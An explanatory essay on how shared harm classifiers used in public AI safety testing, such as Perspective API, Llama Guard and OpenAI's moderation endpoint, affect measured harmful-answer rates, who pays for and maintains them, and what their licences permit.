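# Who pays for and maintains the shared classifiers used in public AI safety testing

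## What shared classifiers do in a safety test, and why few users pay for them

A safety test of an AI model measures how often the model gives harmful answers, such as abuse aimed at a person or instructions for making a weapon. The testers send the model a list of prompts, collect the answers and count the harmful ones. Human readers can do the counting, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that expert reading is costly and hard to scale to thousands of answers, so testers usually use a second program instead. Most choose one that a company, a university group or a public body has already made. A shared classifier, in this sense, is any program that many separate groups rely on to find harmful content or known weaknesses.

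The best-known shared classifier is Google's Perspective API. Google has never charged for it and will close it on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the API.

### From an answer to a published rate

Suppose a group sends 1,000 prompts to a model and runs a classifier over the 1,000 answers. The classifier marks 120 as harmful, and the group publishes a harmful-answer rate of 12%. (Researchers who study attacks on models call a similar figure the attack success rate.) Software for running such tests follows the same steps. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework, a test has a dataset of prompts, a "solver" that puts them to the model, and a "scorer" that uses the classifier to evaluate the answers.

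The 12% looks like a fact about the model, but it depends on the scorer too. Two numbers describe how a classifier errs. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it catches, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. If *p* is the true share of harmful answers, then on average:

published rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

If careful human readers would have found 100 harmful answers among the 1,000, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% would catch 90 of them. With a specificity of 96.7%, it would also wrongly mark about 30 of the 900 harmless answers, for a total of 120, or 12%. A second classifier, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, would catch 70 and wrongly mark 9, so the published rate would drop to 7.9% even though the model's answers were the same. The original 12% could also have come from a model with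 only 50 harmful answers, if the classifier caught 45 of them and wrongly marked 75 harmless ones. Someone who sees only the 12% can't tell whether the model gave 100 harmful answers or 50.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7% when eight scoring methods were applied to identical answers. Some of that difference is error, and some is disagreement about what harm means. In the paper's example, a model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A program that only looks for phrases of refusal counts this as a successful attack, but a human reader may well decide that it could not hurt anyone.

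Testers seldom define harm for themselves. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 39 used a specified classifier. Whoever maintains a popular classifier therefore sets part of the standard for everyone who uses it.

### Four kinds of tool

**A moderation classifier** scores a text or image for harmful content. One example, Perspective API, takes a short text and returns scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and five narrower attributes, such as threat and insult. The tester has to choose a cutoff for treating a text as harmful, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often used ad hoc ones, such as 0.7, without reporting them. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object. Perspective also scores each text by itself, so it can't take into account the question an answer responds to.

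**A guard model** is a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe under a list of hazards. Meta's Llama Guard is the usual example. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the tester gives it a list of hazard categories and a prompt, either alone or with the model's answer. The standard list has 14 categories, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (abuse of code-running tools). Llama Guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories on a second line. Instructions for a nerve agent, for example, should be labeled "unsafe" and S9 (indiscriminate weapons). In *LLaMA Guard 4*, a test from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, the score is the fraction of all answers that the guard model labels safe, and the harmful-answer rate is the remaining fraction. Testers may also rewrite the category descriptions, so two groups that both report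 using Llama Guard may have applied different rules.

**A judge model** is a language model that grades another model's answers using a rubric. Mu describes StrongReject, a published rubric, as working in two steps. The judge reads the harmful question and the answer, then decides whether the answer is a refusal, which scores zero. If it isn't, the judge rates how convincing and how specific the answer is, and the two ratings combine into a score from 0 to 1. This is meant to avoid counting answers that sound compliant but contain nothing useful. The rubric and the language model that applies it are separable and can have different owners. Mu ran five published judging methods on the same underlying model to compare the methods alone.

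**A scanning tool** automatically probes a model for known weaknesses, or checks a model file for malicious code and lists any suspicious contents. Garak, an open-source scanner of the first type from the chip maker Nvidia, sends batches of attack prompts to a model the user names, runs detectors over the replies, and reports how often each kind of attack worked. This type of scanner needs to recognise bad replies, so it may contain a moderation classifier or a judge model that somebody else maintains.

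### Why free tools are not all public goods

Economists' standard account of why useful things go unpaid for starts by asking whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can keep out people who do not pay. For a public good, the answer to both questions is no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as the paradigm case. A club good, such as a cinema, also serves many people without running down, but the supplier can exclude those who do not pay. An ordinary private good, such as food, is one where use leaves less for others and the supplier can exclude people.

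A free rider is someone who benefits from a good without helping to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that tempt people to do this: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than they get back from their contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on anybody else's. A few members can end up paying for everybody. If nobody pays, the good is never produced, and there is a free rider problem even though there are no free riders.

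People who say "the classifier" can mean any of three things, and the economics of each is different, so it isn't enough to call a shared classifier a public good. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), for instance, argues that governments should recognise and fund the infrastructure for evaluating advanced AI as a public good. That may be right about who ought to pay, but it doesn't separate the three cases.

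A guard model consists of trained numbers, called weights, and it has open weights when its owner lets others download and run them. One group's download doesn't leave less for others. The owner can still restrict who downloads the weights, and Meta does this for Llama Guard 3, which is available through gated access and under Meta's licence, according to Mozilla.ai's guide *Llama Guard*. But once thousands of copies are in circulation, it is much harder to keep out people who haven't paid. Open weights are therefore close to a public good, though each user still has to supply a computer, which for Llama Guard 4 needs only a single graphics processor.

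A hosted endpoint is a tool that runs on its owner's computers and that users reach over the internet. Perspective is one, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Every request uses computing power that somebody pays for, and at busy times one user's requests can slow down another's. The owner can also refuse service to anyone. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, required users to apply for access and raised their quotas on request. A hosted endpoint with spare capacity is therefore a club good, and one without it is closer to a private good. Perspective felt like a public good because Google charged nothing for it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) uses a phrase about AI coding tools that also fits Perspective, "a subsidized club good that looks like a public good".

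The same confusion arises with package registries, the free services from which programmers download shared code. In September 2025 the organisations behind several registries published a joint statement, OpenSSF's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). IT Brew (2025) reported that the registries serve billions of downloads a month with money from a small number of companies and non-profits. The code is free to copy, but the servers that distribute it cost more to run as use grows. A follow-up, OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II*, calls for commercial users to pay while individuals keep free access. The owner of a hosted classifier could charge in the same way because it can tell its users apart and refuse access to some, which someone who has released open weights mostly cannot do.

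Maintenance is the third thing, and the easiest to forget. Slurs change and people invent coded language, so somebody has to collect new examples, label them, retrain the model, and check that the new version is no worse than the old one. Somebody also has to answer the users who report mistakes. This work takes skill, and time spent on one user's problem is unavailable for another's. Yet once the maintainer releases a fix, everyone with access can have it. The writer Nadia Asparouhova makes this point about open-source software in general. De Programmatica Ipsum's *Nadia Asparouhova* summarises her argument as saying that people consume open code as a public good but produce it as a commons, a shared stock that overuse can exhaust, and that the scarce resource is the maintainers' attention.

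If Meta stopped all work on Llama Guard tomorrow, every existing copy would keep running and giving the same labels, but it would slowly go out of date. Users of a hosted endpoint lose the tool itself when its owner stops running it.

### Forty groups and one bill

In a hypothetical example, forty groups test AI models with the same classifier, which costs $150,000 a year to maintain. Each group gains $10,000 a year from it, perhaps because it would otherwise have to hire people to read the models' outputs. Together the groups gain $400,000 a year, so the classifier is worth maintaining. If they split the bill evenly, each pays $3,750 and has a net gain of $6,250.

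No group will pay the whole bill, since it would spend $150,000 to gain $10,000. Each group also has reason not to pay its $3,750 share. If the other 39 will keep the tool running anyway, the group gains $10,000 by not paying and $6,250 by paying. If they won't, its $3,750 goes into a fund too small to hire anyone. Paying is in the group's own interest only when the fund is short by $10,000 or less and nobody else will make up the difference, and a group can rarely know when that is the case.

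Dropping out looks safe to any one group, because the other 39 could cover the bill at about $3,846 each. Even 16 groups could cover it at $9,375 each and still be $625 better off than with no tool, while the other 24 paid nothing. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that such a subgroup cannot punish the free riders by withdrawing the good without hurting itself. Every group would like to be one of the 24, but if too many refuse to pay, the tool closes and all 40 are worse off.

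People do not always act purely out of self-interest. In a standard experiment, each of ten students gets €10 and may put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each student ends with €20. A student who gives nothing while the rest give everything ends with €28, so a purely self-interested student would give nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total contributions typically reach 40% to 60% of the best possible level, but they fall when the same people play repeatedly. I expect this decline to matter more for classifiers, because upkeep must be paid for every year and half a salary may not be enough to keep a maintainer. However, students playing for small sums are weak evidence of how laboratories with budgets and reputations behave.

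One large user will pay for the classifier alone if its own gain exceeds the entire cost. For example, a company that gains $200,000 a year from running the classifier across its own products will pay the full $150,000 because it still comes out $50,000 ahead. The 40 small groups benefit too, but the company considers only its own gain when it decides whether to continue. If it moves half its products to a different tool and its gain falls to $100,000, it has reason to stop paying, even though the 41 users together still gain $500,000 from a classifier that costs $150,000.

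Perspective depended on a single payer, Google. Hartmann and colleagues argue that free access drove its adoption and left no alternative when Google withdrew, and they write that "Free is not the same as sustainable". They also attribute the lack of an alternative to how little credit researchers get for building and maintaining measuring tools, which universities treat as service rather than research. If they are right, money alone will not attract enough maintainers, because the work would still look like a poor career choice.

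### One tool for everyone, or several

The main argument for a shared classifier is that it makes results easier to compare. If two groups test two models with different classifiers, a gap between 12% and 8% may come from the models or from the classifiers. Using the same classifier makes the second explanation less likely. Perspective became a reference point largely by being built into RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, and HELM, a broad suite of tests for language models. A shared classifier also saves labour. Mu complains that researchers each validate their chosen scoring method separately, on different data, which repeats similar work and leaves their results hard to compare.

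Comparisons between models can still mislead, though. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that two models with the same true rate will generally get different measured rates unless the judge errs equally often on both. Suppose the classifier that caught 90 of 100 harmful answers and wrongly marked 30 harmless ones is used on a second model. It again catches 90 of 100 harmful answers, but the second model's style leads it to wrongly mark 60 harmless ones. The second model scores 15% and the first 12%, so the second looks more dangerous even though their true rates are equal. This can happen for ordinary reasons, such as one model writing longer answers.

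The other objection is that every test using a shared classifier inherits its mistakes. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A test that relied on it could make a Hindi-speaking model look far politer than it was. Ten more tests could repeat the same error, and their agreement would reassure people. If the groups used several unrelated classifiers instead, at least some of the results would probably conflict and prompt someone to read the model's answers.

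A classifier's mistakes are harder to see when developers also use it to filter their training data. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate models. Perspective too often flags African-American English as toxic, so a developer who filters with it removes a disproportionate amount of that dialect. A tester who then grades the model with Perspective has no way to notice that the dialect is missing.

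Popularity also brings scrutiny. We know about the Hindi score and the treatment of dialect because so many people studied Perspective, and because Jigsaw published a good deal about it, including some of its failures. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than closed competitors that nobody can inspect. On balance I think a common tool is still justified for comparing models, provided that testers also check some answers by a second method. Sharing a tool makes its upkeep more valuable, since one repaired error improves every later test that uses the repaired version, but it doesn't give any single tester a reason to pay for the repair.

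## Finding out who maintains each classifier and who pays

Testers who use a free classifier depend on someone else to fund it, and the funder's name is often missing from papers describing their tests. The owner's name is usually easy to find, but it is harder to learn who pays the staff, when they last released a version, and whether anyone still reads the bug reports.

### Listing what a test depends on

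The paper's methods section and appendices should name the tool that judged answers harmful, perhaps calling it a "classifier", "judge" or "evaluator". Because a paper may mention only the best-known tool it used, the next step is to search the code and its settings files for the names programs use to call outside tools. The command `from_pretrained` loads a downloadable model, and the model's name, such as `meta-llama/Llama-Guard-4-12B`, will be nearby. The term `omni-moderation` points to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, `commentanalyzer` points to Perspective, and a search for `api_key` finds most other hosted services.

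A quick experiment can reveal what the search missed. A researcher can download everything the test needs, save a few answers from an earlier run, disconnect the computer from the internet, and try to score those answers again. If the scoring fails, some part of it probably runs on another organisation's server.

A test can depend on a classifier through its prompts as well as its scoring. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, explains that testers using RealToxicityPrompts feed a model the beginnings of sentences designed to provoke it, then send every completion to Perspective. Perspective had also scored the prompts, so a group that switches to another classifier for the completions still uses a test set built with Perspective's scores.

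Guard models can also be built from another company's model. Roblox (2025) fine-tuned its free guard model, Roblox Guard 1.0, from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Testers who use it depend on Roblox for fixes.

### What to record about each tool

A classifier's owner is the organization that can publish a new version, which may not be the one whose website the tester downloaded it from. For example, Nvidia offers Llama Guard 4 on its own site. Nvidia's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* gives a contact for security concerns about Nvidia's AI, but states that Nvidia neither owns nor developed the model. It lists the release dates as 29 April 2025 on Hugging Face, the site where most open models appear, and May 2025 on Nvidia's site. The Hugging Face date is the one to record, because the May date only shows when Nvidia began to offer a copy.

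The payer is whoever covers the wages and the computing. Owners seldom publish who that is, so the evidence is usually indirect, such as who employs the people who change the code or which grants a paper acknowledges. A tester who relies on such evidence should mark the entry "inferred."

A recently edited web page doesn't show when a classifier was last released. OpenAI gave one version of its moderation model a dated name, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, but its current documentation uses `omni-moderation-latest`. OpenAI tells users there that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that they may need to recalibrate rules based on its scores. Users can't tell from the name "latest" how old the model is or when it last changed.

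The next step is to find out who answers bug reports. An address for reports is weak evidence that anyone reads them. A better check is whether someone who works for the owner replied to any of the ten or so most recent public reports. Owners' promises vary. In the model card for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, a guard model with open weights, OpenAI commits to using feedback that arrives through ROOST, a non-profit for open safety tools. Meta invites reports of weaknesses in Llama Guard 4 but says only that it will look into improvements for future versions.

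Some users also get more attention from maintainers than others. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a two-day event at OpenAI's headquarters for members of the coalition, an industry group against online child abuse. Eleven companies tried OpenAI's moderation endpoint and gpt-oss-safeguard with OpenAI's support, and participants raised problems such as rate limits. A university group that runs into the same limits will probably have to file a report and wait.

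The last entry records what would happen to the test if the tool disappeared. Open weights help only if a group has saved a copy. A group whose program downloads the weights for every run may find that the download page is gone. A scanning tool may start normally and then fail halfway because one of its detectors calls an endpoint that no longer exists.

### Twelve tools in common use

The table below applies the procedure to twelve tools as of early December 2026. Every row treats the owner as the payer, which is an inference. A tester should look up any entry marked "Not established" in the tool's own repository before relying on it. The label does not mean the owner has abandoned the tool.

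| Tool | Owner and presumed payer | Latest dated release | Who answers reports | If the owner stops | Owner's own AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Google, through Jigsaw | No public version dates; closes 31 December 2026 | Jigsaw took usage and quota requests until February 2026 | Scoring stops | Gemini, Gemma |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | OpenAI | 26 September 2024 is the newest dated name; later upgrades not established | Not established | Scoring stops | GPT |
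| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 29 October 2025, as a research preview | OpenAI, through ROOST's online community | Saved copies keep working | GPT |
| Llama Guard | Meta | 29 April 2025 (Llama Guard 4) | Meta invites reports; reply record not established | Saved copies keep working | Llama, Muse |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Not established | Not established | Saved copies keep working | Gemini, Gemma |
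| Granite Guardian | IBM | Not established | Not established | Saved copies keep working | Granite |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Not established | Not established | Saved copies keep working | Qwen |
| WildGuard | Ai2, a non-profit research institute | Not established | Not established | Saved copies keep working | OLMo |
| HarmBench classifier | Center for AI Safety and academic authors | Not established | Not established | Saved copies keep working | None |
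| Detoxify | Unitary, a content-moderation company | Not established | Not established | Saved copies keep working | No general-purpose models |
| garak | Nvidia | Not established | Not established | Saved copies run, but hosted detectors may fail | Nemotron |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Not established | Not established | Saved copies run, but hosted judges may fail | Phi |

Only two of the twelve classifiers, Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint, stop working if their owners switch off a server. From January 2027, OpenAI's will be the only one of the two left. Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's endpoint recreates the conditions that made researchers dependent on Perspective, since it is free, has a fixed list of categories, and may change while keeping the same name.

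For the other ten, a tester has to use the release date and the record of replies to tell whether the tool still has a maintainer, but those columns have the most gaps.

### Why companies give classifiers away

All twelve tools are free to download or call. The companies behind most of them could have kept them private or charged for them, and their reasons for not doing so give some indication of how long the tools will stay free.

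Often the company needs the tool anyway. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the model as an open version of Safety Reasoner, a program OpenAI uses to check the output of its own products. In some launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total computing power to this kind of safety reasoning. A company that already uses that much computing power gives up little by publishing a smaller version, and outsiders then test it for free. Such a company is the large user in the earlier example of forty groups and one bill, since its own gain covers the entire cost.

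A free classifier can also help sell another product. OpenAI's customers can now ask for moderation scores in the same request they send to GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores are free, and they make it easier for customers to offer the paid model to the public.

Both of these reasons depend on the company's own products, so they lapse when the products change. Google built Perspective to help moderators of comment sections, and Vasserman said that its use on language models emerged later. By then Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were all using it to evaluate their models, so Google was paying for part of its rivals' testing. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI capabilities have evolved and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool" of this kind. Some researchers still want such a tool, but Google never funded Perspective to meet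 their demand.

OpenAI could end up in a similar position without closing anything, because Safety Reasoner can keep improving inside the company while the published copy stays as it was in October 2025. At launch, Safety Reasoner already did marginally better than the published copy on ToxicChat, a public set of users' messages to a chatbot. The published copy did slightly better on another set, but the difference was too small to mean much. OpenAI has committed to working with users on future releases, but the card gives no date for one.

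Reputation is another motive. Roblox announced that its guard model outperformed Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and several others on standard benchmarks, a claim that brings attention to a company better known for games. Such comparisons call for some caution because guard models follow different rules about what counts as unsafe. Meta left competitors out of its own comparisons for Llama Guard 4, saying they were typically not aligned with its policy. Companies also get most of the credit at launch and little for later maintenance, such as fixing the labels for a new slur, so a tool that exists mainly for reputation may get very little upkeep.

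A company that supplies a classifier also influences what counts as harmful. OpenAI's endpoint treats abuse aimed at a non-protected group, such as chess players, as harassment, not hate. Llama Guard has a category for false statements about how or when to vote, but OpenAI's thirteen categories include no equivalent. If a model gives the wrong date for an election, a tester who uses Llama Guard should count the answer as harmful, while a tester who uses OpenAI's endpoint probably won't. When Meta released Llama Guard 3, it said it was working with partners to create industry-wide standards. Meta's *Llama Protections* lists MLCommons, an industry consortium, among the company's partners, and Llama Guard 4 follows MLCommons's hazard list with one added category.

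This reason may weaken as more guard models let the tester write the policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. But writing a policy takes work, and many testers will use an existing one. OpenAI has published a set of teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard through ROOST, so it can still shape the definitions used by anyone who doesn't write their own. An owner can also lose interest once other people have built its definition into their tests, because the definition will stay in use whether or not the owner keeps repairing the tool.

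Regulation works less directly. Perspective appeared in 2017, the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and Hartmann and colleagues count this pressure among the reasons for the tool's rise. They also report that since 2024 platforms have cut moderation staff and loosened their content rules, despite new laws in the EU and the UK. Tighter regulation did not save Perspective because it requires platforms to police their own services but does not require them to supply outsiders with a free classifier.

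The hope of avoiding regulation can also motivate companies to support free safeguards. Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that when Meta released an open model in August 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower US barriers to such models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. A company that makes this argument has an interest in being able to point to free safeguards, though less so if the rules were settled, whether for or against it.

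### Meta after Muse Spark

Meta's Llama Guard shows that it can be hard to tell whether a free classifier will continue to be developed. Llama Guard is based on Llama, Meta's family of open models, and each version built on work that Meta had already paid for. To make Llama Guard 4, Meta took Llama 4 Scout, in which many layers combine one shared block with sixteen specialised ones, and removed the specialised blocks. Without any further general training, it then trained the remaining model to label content, mostly with data from earlier Llama Guards, plus new examples in several languages and with several images. This approach is cheap only for a company that has just trained Llama 4.

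Meta also recommended Llama Guard as a protection for deployed models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a passage from the Llama 4 model card in which Meta told developers not to deploy the model in isolation and named Llama Guard first among the protections they should add.

New versions brought modest gains. On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe answers, 4 percentage points more than Llama Guard 3, and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, 3 points fewer. If the series ends, users will miss improvements of about this size and any adjustment to new kinds of harm.

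On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model in a year, without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models. *Life After Llama* reported concern among developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. Llama Guard was now in an awkward position, because Meta had no new open model to base it on or for outsiders to protect with it.

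Meta soon returned to releasing open models. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller relative of Muse Spark, under a permissive licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). On 15 October it published the weights of a much larger model (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as Muse Spark 1.2. A retreat from open models therefore no longer explains Llama Guard's uncertain future.

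Yet the return to open weights has not settled the matter. *Muse Glimmer 30B* is a copy of Meta's Glimmer model card published by Unsloth, a company that repackages open models. In it, Meta again recommends "additional guardrails" and describes testing Glimmer together with "those safeguards", but does not name Llama Guard or any other tool. The card also lists grading other models' answers as an intended use, which would make Glimmer a judge model, but does not present it as a successor to Llama Guard.

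Meta still offers Llama Guard. The menu in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a developer page that also links to the Muse models, includes Llama Guard 4. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, a newer page, has a "Llama Protections" heading under safety. Neither entry contains a retirement date or a promise of Llama Guard 5. In December 2026, the newest version is 19 months old. A tester should record it as available, with its last release in April 2025 and no stated plans for its future.

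This silence doesn't necessarily mean Meta has decided to stop. The company might still build a new guard model from an open Muse model, or hand the series to someone else, as it did when it transferred the testing platform Dynabench to MLCommons in 2022. Either step would require people at Meta to see Llama Guard as part of their job, and we can't tell from a menu entry whether anyone does.

### Scanners that larger firms have bought

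Who pays for a tool can also change when the company behind it is sold. Promptfoo and Protect AI were startups that offered free scanning tools alongside paid products. Promptfoo's free program runs attack prompts against a model and grades the replies. Protect AI's best-known free tool, ModelScan, checks model files for malicious code. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, bought Protect AI in 2025, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo.

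An acquisition can help a free tool, since a large owner can afford more engineers than a start-up. It can also remove the business reason for maintaining the tool. A start-up gives away a scanner so that users will later pay for the full product, but a buyer may want only the staff, or may prefer to put new features into its own paid service. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo also creates a potential conflict of interest, because people use the program to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors.

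An acquisition announcement is poor evidence that a tool will be maintained, even if the buyer promises to keep it free. It is not established whether the free versions of Promptfoo and ModelScan still get regular fixes, so testers should check their repositories before building on either, comparing the months since the sale with the year before it. If releases have become less frequent, or new attack types appear only in the paid product, the free version is turning into a demo. Scanners become outdated faster than most classifiers because developers train their models to resist the attacks on a scanner's list.

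### One payer, who often makes the models too

Eleven of the twelve tools in the table have a single organisation behind them. The exception is the HarmBench classifier, which the Center for AI Safety made with academic authors. Its authors do not necessarily fund it, and the arrangement does not oblige any of them to pay for repairs. The twelve tools come from only ten sources, because Google and OpenAI own two each.

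Ten of the twelve classifiers belong to organisations that make AI models, and these organisations account for eight of the ten owners. Such a company can choose when to update the tool that grades its own models and its rivals'. A simpler problem arises even when the company acts in good faith. OpenAI trains its reasoning models on its safety policies and has built classifiers to enforce those policies, so a test that grades an OpenAI model with OpenAI's moderation endpoint partly measures whether two products of the same company agree.

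Llama Guard 4 is even more closely related to one of the models it might grade, because Meta made it from part of Llama 4 Scout. Meta warns that what the classifier learned in its original training may limit its judgement, and that some categories, such as defamation, require up-to-date facts. Suppose Llama 4 Scout generates a false claim that a real official committed a crime. Llama Guard 4 needs accurate information about the official to label the claim correctly, but it learned its facts from the same training. It would be more likely to detect mistakes made by a rival's model with different gaps in its knowledge.

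A tester can reduce the problem by adding a second classifier from an owner that did not make the model under test. The owner's name doesn't always show whether the classifier is independent of the model's maker. Unitary doesn't compete with Google, but it trained Detoxify on data from three public competitions run by Google's Jigsaw unit, so testing a Google model with Detoxify still applies Google's definition of toxicity.

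## Checking the terms of access and what open weights secure

A tester who finds a classifier from a suitably independent owner still needs permission to use it. All twelve tools in the table above are free, but their owners decide who may use them, how often, where and for what purpose. The owners' terms also determine whether a tester may keep a copy of a tool in case its owner stops maintaining it.

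### Restrictions in the order a tester meets them

Some owners approve each user. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for detecting child sexual abuse in images. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI offers it "at no cost to organizations that apply and are approved". Applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. Coop, ROOST's free moderation software, provides both functions for small websites. A university group that wants to measure the classifier's accuracy may find it harder to qualify because it has no users' uploads to review.

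Other owners admit almost anyone but limit how much each user can send. OpenAI describes its moderation model as "free for use with certain rate limits". Such limits can determine which tool a study uses. For *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) planned to grade 3,000 chatbot messages with judge models from three companies, including a preview version of Google's Gemini. Google capped the preview at about 8.5 requests a minute, with no way to raise the limit, so the researchers switched to an established Gemini model before collecting any data. At that rate, grading every message once would have taken about six hours, and a study also needs trial runs and retries.

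Downloading a tool means accepting its licence, often by ticking a box. For Llama Guard 4, the licence is Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, which also requires users to "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy for the Llama Materials". That policy is on a separate web page, so a tester who saves only the licence is missing part of the contract. Companies that host a copy may add their own terms, as Meta warns in its answers to developers' questions, so two testers can run identical weights under different contracts. Nvidia, for example, lists its own trial terms and model licence beside Meta's.

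The contract may exclude certain countries or uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals "domiciled in" the European Union and from companies with their "principal place of business" there. It also forbids using Llama 4 to interact with outside tools or models "designed to generate unlawful content". Safety testers sometimes do this on purpose, for example by using Llama Guard 4 to count the harmful answers from a model that someone has stripped of its safeguards. Read literally, the policy forbids that test. Meta would probably not object, but the testers would be relying on its goodwill rather than its licence.

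Some owners also restrict what a tester may do with the labels, such as using them to train a cheaper guard model. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred users from using the model's output to "improve any other large language model" outside the Llama 2 family. By Llama 4, Meta had replaced this ban with a requirement that anyone who trains a model on Llama's output and distributes it give it a name that begins with "Llama". But the HarmBench classifier is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so the old ban probably still covers its labels.

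Finally, researchers may never release the judge. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, put harmful prompts in Chinese to four language models and collected 37,660 answers. A panel of models labelled each answer safe, unsafe or disputed, and three safety experts checked samples without seeing the panel's labels. The team published the answers, the labels, and the verdicts and prompts of seven other judges. They did not publish the panel's prompts, the policy it applied, or the code that settled its disagreements. An outsider can recompute how often each of the seven judges agreed with the panel, but can't use the panel to label a fifth model's answers.

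### Whether the EU clause reaches Llama Guard 4

The clause covering "any multimodal models included in Llama 4" probably applies to Llama Guard 4. The classifier reads both text and images, Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, and Nvidia lists the Llama 4 licence among its terms. This is an inference, because the clause doesn't mention Llama Guard by name. A lawyer could argue that a separate classifier is not "included in Llama 4", but it would be risky for a tester to build a project on that argument.

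Meta has enforced the same wording before. When it released Llama 3.2 in 2024, Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded a notice on the multimodal models' Hugging Face pages that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. Nvidia lists the "deployment geography" of its copy of Llama Guard 4 as "Global". A company in Berlin might therefore easily obtain the files but would still lack the right to use them, because that right has to come from Meta.

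The clause covers a company based in Berlin, but not the Paris office of a company based mainly in California. It may not cover a public university, which isn't obviously a "company", but it does cover a researcher who lives in the EU and downloads the model personally, as an individual domiciled there.

Meta makes an exception for end users of a product or service that contains one of these models, so the Berlin company could probably use an American firm's testing service that runs Llama Guard 4. It would get scores but no copy of the model to archive, and it would depend on the American firm as Perspective's users depended on Google.

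Llama Guard 3-8B is a better fallback for text because it doesn't handle images and so falls outside the clause. In English it catches slightly less than its successor. Across seven other languages, including French, German, Italian and Spanish, the older model catches 45% of unsafe answers and the newer one 43%, judging by Meta's figures on Nvidia's site. The older model wrongly flags 4% of safe answers and the newer one 3%. European testers therefore lose little by using the older model, although both miss more than half of the unsafe answers in these languages. For images, they could try Shieldstral, a small classifier that the French company Mistral released this year. ROOST lists it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limits by country.

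### What three common licences allow

A tester who is allowed to run a classifier may also want to fix it or send it to a reviewer who doubts a result. The table compares the Llama 4 licence, Google's Gemma terms (which apply to ShieldGemma) and Apache 2.0 (which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss-safeguard).

| May a tester... | Llama 4 community licence | Gemma terms | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the tool and keep it? | Yes, within the use policy and the EU clause | Yes, within Google's list of prohibited uses | Yes, for any purpose |
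| Alter it? | Yes, but a distributed version needs a name that begins with "Llama" | Yes, with a notice on changed files | Yes, with a notice on changed files |
| Rehost it for others? | Yes, with the licence, an attribution notice and the words "Built with Llama" | Yes, with the terms and a notice, and recipients must accept the same limits on use | Yes, with the licence and any existing notices |
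| Publish test results? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lose the right to a saved copy? | Yes, if the tester breaks the terms | Yes, if the tester breaks the terms | The copyright grant is irrevocable for those who comply |

The three licenses hardly differ for a group that only wants to run a classifier and publish a harmful-answer rate. The differences matter if the group also shares the classifier. Apache 2.0 lets it post the weights with its results and do nothing further, while the other two require it to pass on restrictions that a reader in another country may be unable to accept.

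Since Llama 2, Llama licences have also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. This affects few testers, but those few include some of Meta's largest rivals, which might have good reason to check Llama Guard's labels.

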